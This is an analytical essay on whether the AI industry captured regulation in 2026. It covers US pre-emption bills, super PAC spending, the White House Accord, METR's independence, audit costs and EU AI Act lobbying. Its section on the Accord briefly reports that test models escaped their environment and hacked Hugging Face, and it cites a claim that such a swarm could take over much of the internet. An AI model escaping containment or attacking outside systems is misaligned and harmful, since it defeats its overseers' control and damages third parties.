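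The June draft went further. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists two California laws that the draft would have overridden, at least in part. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the draft would have limited such transparency duties to the largest companies. The other requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video, and the draft offered voluntary standards instead. These laws help outsiders find out what a model was trained on and what it produced. Overriding them might harm nobody at first, but it could make later harms harder to trace and so lower the correction rate. The draft did preserve product liability claims, so courts could still have repaired some of the damage.

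### The case for one national standard

A company trains a model once and sells it in every state, so any state that regulates training in effect does so for the whole country. Voters in Texas have no say in a California law that shapes the models they use. This is a reasonable argument for federal rules, even if one distrusts the companies that put it forward.

At a debate on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States may also define AI products differently. Schruers said such conflicts burden small businesses most, and some might withdraw from the more difficult states. If so, a patchwork of state laws could itself protect incumbents, since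 new firms, unlike large ones, can't afford lawyers in 50 states.

The CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the CCIA's economist assumed would follow. The estimate therefore depends almost completely on how much state laws slow adoption, which is disputed.

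At the same debate, Fiefia answered that states had acted because Congress had not, and that even a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of EPIC accepted that a federal law could bring consistency, but wanted it to match the strongest protections states had adopted. Schruers said that pre-emption "for its own sake" was not the aim. Their positions are closer than the slogans suggest. They still disagree, largely about how strong a federal law must be before states give way to it. Whether pre-emption would be against the public interest also depends on how strong that law is.

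### Following the money

Two networks of super PACs fought over state AI laws in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave another $25 million.

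Public First, which wants stricter rules, started some months later to oppose it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its related nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic prohibits spending its donations on elections. Those donations can still help campaigns indirectly, because paying for the nonprofit's other work can leave more of its other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

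Published figures for Leading the Future's income vary widely. HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. The larger figure seems to include affiliated groups, including a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. By April 2026, the network put its total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NDTV Profit describes that sum as money committed, so some of it may not have been received yet.

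Totals for both sides combined differ even more, because they include different things. The largest comes from the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by a group that favours stricter limits on political money.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two networks in the primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle | Stan |
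| About $117 million | At least $54 million spent by Leading the Future, plus more than $63 million that Public First reports spending | NDTV Profit |
| Over $180 million | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, spent or not | Campaign Legal Center |

The $79 million excludes spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. By any of these counts, the AI networks were not the biggest spenders. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million, and Musk alone spent more than $445 million. Some of the AI money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays a finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

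POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older and larger technology firms spend far more. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million in 2025 alone, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic, which calls for more regulation, spent $1.56 million and OpenAI spent $1.02 million.

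A tightening race could explain this growth, but so could the amount of legislation. Congress was considering at least 99 AI bills, and companies lobby more when there are more bills. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are another reason to doubt the race explanation. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly both qualify, so the bill would do little to move either ahead of the other. Investors with stakes across the industry have a simpler motive for opposing strict rules, because rules cost money whether or not anyone is racing.

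### The Bores race

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running for the open, safely Democratic seat. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him, partly on advertisements attacking his past work at the data company Palantir.

Groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than twice as much to support Bores. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* puts their total at more than $19 million, including over $13 million from a Public First super PAC. NDTV Profit attributes $15 million to Public First. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million covers both the network that supported Bores and the one that opposed him, but leaves out the independent groups that also backed him.

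Bores lost to Micah Lasher, about 35% to 39%. With a four-point margin, $8 million of attacks could have mattered, but Lasher had begun well ahead. The retiring congressman and the governor had both endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind his campaign. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. His odds may have improved because of his supporters' money or because the attacks made him famous, but nobody can separate the two effects.

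The industry also gained little on policy from Lasher's victory. He had campaigned on AI safety too, and he supported a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat.

The result cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

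### The November results

Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won. Public First supported 17, and 10 won. NDTV Profit reported these counts shortly after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The success rates of 85% and 59% are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its support.

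Its spending shows this more clearly than its list of winners does. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Their candidate, Republican Darline Graham, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

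Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law. Both are Democrats, and their party did very well nationally, taking at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. That national swing probably affected the results on both sides more than the $117 million did.

AI had become more important to voters during the year. A survey that Fortune (2026) described in June ranked it 29th of 39 issues. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The second question mixes worries about AI itself with anger over data centres and power bills. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found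 that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one.

### What regulators read

Federal agencies can also take up pre-emption, as the FTC's proposed statement shows, and they hear from companies just as Congress does. Businesses sent 709 of the public comments on AI that Tran and colleagues studied, more than any other kind of commenter. They cited few sources, mostly websites. Comments from universities cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments of the same length.

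The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, as earlier studies had found in public health. About half of business comments cited the company's own material, but that share was not reliably different from other groups'. Just 38 of 779 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses, while 13 were civil society groups.

One exploratory result does fit the worry about information capture. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38% for universities. But the business figure is based on only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research, so the result justifies further study but little more.

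Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have an outsized influence on final rules, but also that about two-thirds of the time when agencies refer to a comment, they don't change the binding text.

### Was it capture?

The industry has so far failed to achieve its main aim, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. The Senate rejected the moratorium, the executive order did not override any state law by itself, and the leading bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. So no outcome here could meet the two-part test for capture.

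Smaller outcomes are better candidates for capture. Colorado weakened its law after an AI company and the federal government sued. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it in 2024, so the state might well have rewritten it anyway. New York cut the RAISE Act's fines before the law had been used. If companies' lobbying caused the cut and the public is worse off for it, the cut would be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

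The cause is easier to see in Utah, where the bill had no opposition in committee and died after the White House objected. That objection would count as industry influence only if companies had shaped the White House's view. The Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies' donations to Trump's inauguration bought influence over policy. This is plausible, but the administration also had its own reasons to want fast AI development, including competition with China.

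The industry's role in the absence of a federal safety law is harder to judge. Fortune observed in June that a slow Congress favours Leading the Future, but Congress is slow about nearly everything, so the industry can't take much credit for the delay. Stopping a law also takes far less support than passing one. A bill must clear both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and escape a presidential veto. Even if all 56 Democrats support an AI bill in 2027, they will need four Republicans. A lobby can therefore lose dozens of elections and still block the bill if enough of the other 44 senators side with it.

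For the same reason, election results don't show whether capture worked. Leading the Future helped elect Byron Donalds as governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of its spending on congressional races, has called for federal guardrails. Public First's spending needs the same scrutiny, especially given the charge that Anthropic seeks rules that would benefit itself. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, but it may have done so because she already favoured such laws.

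Deterrence is the effect of this spending that is hardest to see in election results. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and so warned other politicians not to cross the cryptocurrency industry. Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told WUWM that the AI groups' spending was largely meant to send a similar message. The $8 million spent against Bores was worthwhile for the industry if it persuaded ten legislators to drop a bill or leave out an audit requirement.

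The threat seems to have weakened. Brown won back a Senate seat in November 2026. Fiefia defied the White House, won easily, and plans to bring back his bill. Members of Congress introduced their strictest AI proposals after the Bores race, and more than two dozen House members joined a new AI safety caucus. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would now fear angry voters more than the industry's money.

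But these examples all come from people who spoke up, so they leave out legislators who stayed quiet. Legislators who weakened a bill before introducing it also have no reason to explain why. Interviewing their staff confidentially, or comparing early drafts with the bills they introduced, could show whether the spending against Bores influenced them.

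## The White House Accord and the claim that safety rules protect large firms

While Congress argued over pre-emption, the White House asked developers for commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of how companies should control their most capable models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

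The meeting followed a run of security failures. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents, as Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

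Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditor, and makes sure problems get fixed.

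The accord has no penalties for violations and no body to enforce it. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it lacks a formal enforcement mechanism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, and the signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

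The auditor has a narrow job, which is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so it could pass even if they catch very little, provided that they work as designed. The accord also names only large threats, so, like the FRONTIER Act, it would do little about diffuse harm.

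CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the administration and the companies set on 3 December. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will put internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. None of the dates is for publishing findings or fixing faults.

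### Capture through weak rules

Critics of self-policing see the accord as a weak rule that suits the companies it covers. Those companies write the standard, employ the people who apply it and choose the auditor who checks it. Two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, given that a few companies are racing for customers and investors.

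Some evidence supports this reading. Walker notes that the accord's rules resemble what the companies were already doing. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, an internal team may achieve little unless the board committee is willing to overrule management.

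But weak promises are not enough to meet the two-part test for capture. The accord repealed no law, and state rules such as the safety audits required in Illinois remain in force. The accord would harm the public only if it replaced something stricter. The law firm Crowell & Moring gives a possible case in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In June Trump had ordered a system for the government to examine frontier models before release, and the firm thinks the White House then "went in the other direction". But that system was also voluntary, as were the safety commitments President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. It is also not clear that the accord has satisfied Congress, where members proposed stricter bills within weeks.

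The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks thought the real danger of capture came from the stricter rules that Amodei wanted.

### From licensing to "pacing the frontier"

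That accusation goes back to the 2023 debate on licensing. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. In July Amodei asked senators for a "testing and auditing regime", a request that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* treats as the start of a long campaign for rules that favour Anthropic. Critics saw such proposals as what Stigler called control over entry, because a company with a large legal department can get a licence more easily than a startup.

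In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had just become the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, a California law that requires transparency from developers and protects whistleblowers. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company would have preferred a federal standard and had backed the state law only because Congress was not acting. Clark also said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

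By the summer of 2026 the companies were making more detailed proposals. In June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify several state laws, which Khan (2026) reviews in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Amodei and others favoured a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers, to test models before release. Sacks called this "a DMV for AI" (the DMV is where Americans queue for driving licences) and predicted that it would slow companies down and let China win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks.

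On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for developers to slow down. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

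The second step would have rivals agree to compete less, which antitrust law normally forbids, so Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver. Sacks replied "go ahead" the next day. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He said they should stop asking for a "cartel", for an approval process that would replace product liability, and for evaluators to police weaker competitors. If they refused to slow down without these things, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length.

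The charge of forming a cartel is hard to dismiss. In Gan's model of the race, the labs' joint payoff is highest when they all follow a slow common rule, so a cartel and a safety regulator could choose the same speed. A company's support for a shared slowdown therefore doesn't reveal its motive, since a company that feared a catastrophe and one that wanted less competitive pressure would both sign.

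Sacks's alternative is less convincing, because in Gan's model a lab that slows down alone does fairly little to reduce the risk. Sacks also suggested that the two companies "agree not to build" superintelligence, but such an agreement might break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies needed no waiver to discuss safety, and several antitrust experts agreed, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. They may well be right about discussing safety, but that doesn't mean the companies could legally agree on how fast each may improve its products.

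### Bootleggers, Baptists and the "moat"

Capture through strict rules can happen without anyone being cynical. The economist Bruce Yandle named the mechanism after two groups that supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons, which gave the law a respectable justification. Bootleggers wanted them because they made money selling alcohol illegally when the shops were shut.

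An essay from the R Street Institute applies the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI. People who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and established developers are the bootleggers. Competition gives the developers a motive to burden their rivals. The quality-adjusted price of AI models has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. Public fear makes strict rules easier to pass and the developers' motive harder to see. Metcalf (2025), in *AI & Society*, likewise warned that industry could capture AI safety regulation.

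A safety rule, like the drug and banking rules in Peltzman's examples, may be worth having even if a bootlegger profits from it. The theory is also hard to refute, because it fits equally well whether or not an executive who asks for regulation is sincere.

R Street's preferred alternative is private governance, in which competing private bodies set and check standards. The idea is that an evaluator with low standards would lose its credibility and then its customers. This remedy for capture is fairly close to the accord, which the other camp considers an example of capture. But customers can punish a careless evaluator only if they learn what it missed, and the accord does not require auditors to publish anything. Credit-rating agencies, one of R Street's examples, are not a reassuring precedent. Issuers of securities pay the agencies that rate them, and before 2008 those agencies gave their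 top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

In mid-September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He later accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), Timothy Carney argues that "capture" is too mild a word, because big companies are the source of the regulations and have no need to capture them.

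The people who make this charge disagree about the market. Sacks describes a duopoly whose lead is growing. But Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August Ferguson had called competition between developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. Ferguson's description makes the better case for capture, because the two leaders have far more reason to want protection from newcomers who can build good models cheaply than from rivals who can't catch up anyway.

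The day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks. It was expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. So a regulator who distrusts new safety rules was investigating safety under existing consumer protection law, which applies to firms of every size.

### Who pays for a $5 million audit

The claim that audits protect large firms rests partly on the fact that a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay $5 million a year for an audit. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 25% for a startup that takes in $20 million. The startup might have to close or sell itself to the larger company.

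The size of the audit matters a great deal. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for outside evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year. No law requires this investment in a new kind of work, but it gives an idea of what a far more thorough requirement might cost.

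| Company's yearly revenue | $5 million audit | $200 million evaluation programme |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% of revenue | Ten times revenue |
| $500 million | 1% | 40% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 4% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 2% |

The second reading would be right if these costs fell on everyone, but a legislature can exempt small developers. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act start at $5 billion in revenue, so the startup with $20 million and the company with $500 million would both pay nothing. Only the incumbents would pay for the audit, and they would pay little, which is the opposite of what Stigler described. Even without an exemption, a $5 million audit would add only 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

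Even with an exemption, safety rules could still favor large firms, because the threshold may use the wrong measure. A new frontier developer can spend billions on training before it sells much, so a rule based on model size would cover it while a rule based on revenue would not. A legislature could also lower the threshold later, perhaps with the incumbents' encouragement. Delays can also hurt more than fees. A challenger just above the threshold and funded by investors might not survive a six-month wait for approval that a profitable company could easily absorb. The strongest form of Sacks's complaint is therefore about waiting for approval, and it applies to audits only if a model must pass one before release.

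Exemptions also create a safety risk. If capable models are getting cheaper to build, as Ferguson says, a small company may one day build a dangerous one without reaching the revenue threshold. Lawmakers can choose between easing the burden on small firms and protecting the public from them, and a revenue threshold mostly eases the burden.

A Townhall column by Erick Erickson, who says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it, proposes liability as an alternative. An audit costs much the same whatever the product does, whereas liability grows with the damage, so a harmless startup would pay almost nothing. This is a good argument for large, visible accidents, provided the company can pay. A startup that caused $1 billion in damage would go bankrupt. Liability also works badly for diffuse harm.

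### Whether METR is independent

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by a former OpenAI researcher, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Other staff have come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

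When Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", he was referring to its donors and family connections as well as its employees. The American Conservative reports that part of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The writer Kevin Bass points to another link through the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who put an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. *Forbes* valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025. Bass claims that wealth of this kind helps fund the foundations behind METR. Protos described the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not check it. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of those foundations, said it had not received the shares, and Moskovitz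 said they brought him no personal benefit.

METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It raised $71 million from donors in six months, and several of its supporting foundations, such as the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, are not known for ties to AI companies. It accepts free use of the models it tests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, disclosed that METR had received computing credits from developers and had only informal arrangements with them.

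METR's published work is better evidence of whether it is independent than its list of donors is. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that one catastrophic risk was very low. The review criticized Anthropic's reasoning and did not show that the risk was high, but a captive evaluator would be unlikely to publish it. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public while its chief executive called for a slowdown. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

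Anthropic removed material from the same report, which limited what METR could say about the rate of acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is a more serious weakness than the donors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier assessment of several developers, explains that the companies approved which non-public information could appear. Companies have legitimate secrets, some of which would help hackers. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access, and needs its permission to disclose what it learned, can be honest and still leave the public poorly informed, which would be epistemic capture even without a corrupt payment.

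Anthropic partly accepts the concern about money. It is paying Accenture directly for now because it considers the work urgent, but says long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". It also wants METR to take part using METR's own funds. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what these evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for an independent evaluator. Under these conditions, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. METR seems to meet these conditions. Accenture may have more trouble with the one on other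 business, since it helps companies around the world deploy AI and any large business with Anthropic would give it something to lose.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The two accusations lead to different predictions. If companies capture regulation through self-policing, they should keep control over who audits them, whether the results are published and what happens when they fail. If they capture it through strict rules, they should support requirements that fall heavily on smaller rivals, and fewer new developers should enter the market afterwards. The first prediction is easier to check because some self-policing arrangements already exist.

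| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | What outsiders can read | Who can enforce the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company that hires it | No duty to publish; reports go to a board committee | The company's own board |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, for now | No settled standard | Anthropic |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | METR's donors | A public report with Anthropic's redactions | Nobody |

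On all three counts, the accord looks more like weak regulation than a barrier to entry. One possible route to outside enforcement is an FTC deception case. Under Ferguson, the agency has concentrated on companies whose products fall short of their marketing, so it might act against a signatory that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord. State laws may also fill some of the gaps. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, which should make it harder for companies to hire an auditor just because it is friendly to them.

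The evidence on strict rules is more mixed. Anthropic's support for laws with high thresholds is hard to explain as an attack on startups, because those laws exempt them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed compulsory audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A speed limit could still protect the leaders if it stopped the companies just behind them from catching up, so it matters whether a lagging developer may continue at full speed until it reaches the leaders' level.

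A draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress complicates both accusations. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the leaked draft as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. The critic Nathan Calvin thought the draft would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53 and the delayed release of a model called Mythos. Those costs are evidence of sincerity, but they are little help in judging the draft. A company that asks for strict audits of its safety work may still want only weak restrictions when it fails one.

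Comparing the draft with whatever Congress passes would help, especially the clauses on who can stop a release. In the meantime, an auditor that finds a serious fault in 2027 will report it to a committee of the company's board, and the accord does not require the auditor or the committee to tell anyone else.

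## Industry lobbying and the changes to the EU AI Act

The US disputes mostly concern laws that Congress has not passed, whereas the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and amended it two years later. Readers can therefore compare the text before and after companies asked for changes. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies sought changes while governments negotiated the law in 2023, while experts wrote a code of practice in 2024 and 2025, and when the European Commission, the EU's executive, reopened the law in late 2025.

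Most of the evidence on this lobbying comes from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany. Both want tight limits on corporate access. Many news stories repeat their findings, so ten articles may rest on a single investigation. The groups' source material is better than these limitations suggest, because much of it comes from the EU's lobby register and from documents that officials had to release.

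### General-purpose models in 2023

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. When member states considered adding some in 2022, Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which then chaired their negotiations. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft saw "no need for the AI Act to have a specific section" on such models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes wider lobbying by large technology firms to keep these models out of the Act.

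In June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament voted to make developers of all foundation models, now usually called general-purpose models, identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Under the final Act, only developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risks, and the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. All developers must publish a summary of their training data, and most must document how their models work, but developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. A European think-tank researcher told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to widen the open-source exemption and raise the computing threshold.

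Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* reports that 66% of the meetings that members of the Parliament held on the Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, as were 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. Meta proposed 134 pages of detailed changes. Nobody has similar figures for the Council, where the member states negotiate. This is a serious gap because the strongest resistance to binding rules came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023 they proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

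France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, a Paris company founded that year. Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs until 2022, had become a Mistral shareholder and adviser. Birhane and colleagues cite this as an example of the revolving door. O understood how the government worked and stood to gain from light rules. But France would probably have wanted to protect Mistral anyway, and O's shares can't explain why Germany and Italy took the same position. The three governments also lost the main argument, since the Act made the duties binding and backed them with fines.

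The industry failed to keep general-purpose models out of the law, but the law covers fewer of them than the Parliament wanted. A computing threshold can also be defended on its merits, since it spares small developers.

### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how developers of general-purpose models can comply. The Commission appointed 13 experts to write it, who started in September 2024 and took comments from some 1,000 participants, as Euronews (2025) reports. Two campaign groups concluded that technology companies still had "structural advantages", including more access to the drafting process. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies said to have had this access.

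The companies did not feel in control of the drafting. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German lobby register, complained that members of civil society led the working groups and that the draft risked "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". These complaints are compatible with privileged access, since companies can have such access to drafters who disagree with them.

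The clearest change came in the third draft of the Code, in March 2025, which moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the systemic risks that developers had to assess to a list of risks they could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that they blamed lobbying by US technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration, whose mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the Code.

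The final Code of July 2025 names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more say over which ones count. Discrimination by a widely used model is a typical diffuse harm, since it may mean that each person misses one interview or gets a slightly worse loan. The final Code dropped it from the required list but kept the dramatic risks, the same pattern as in the US FRONTIER Act.

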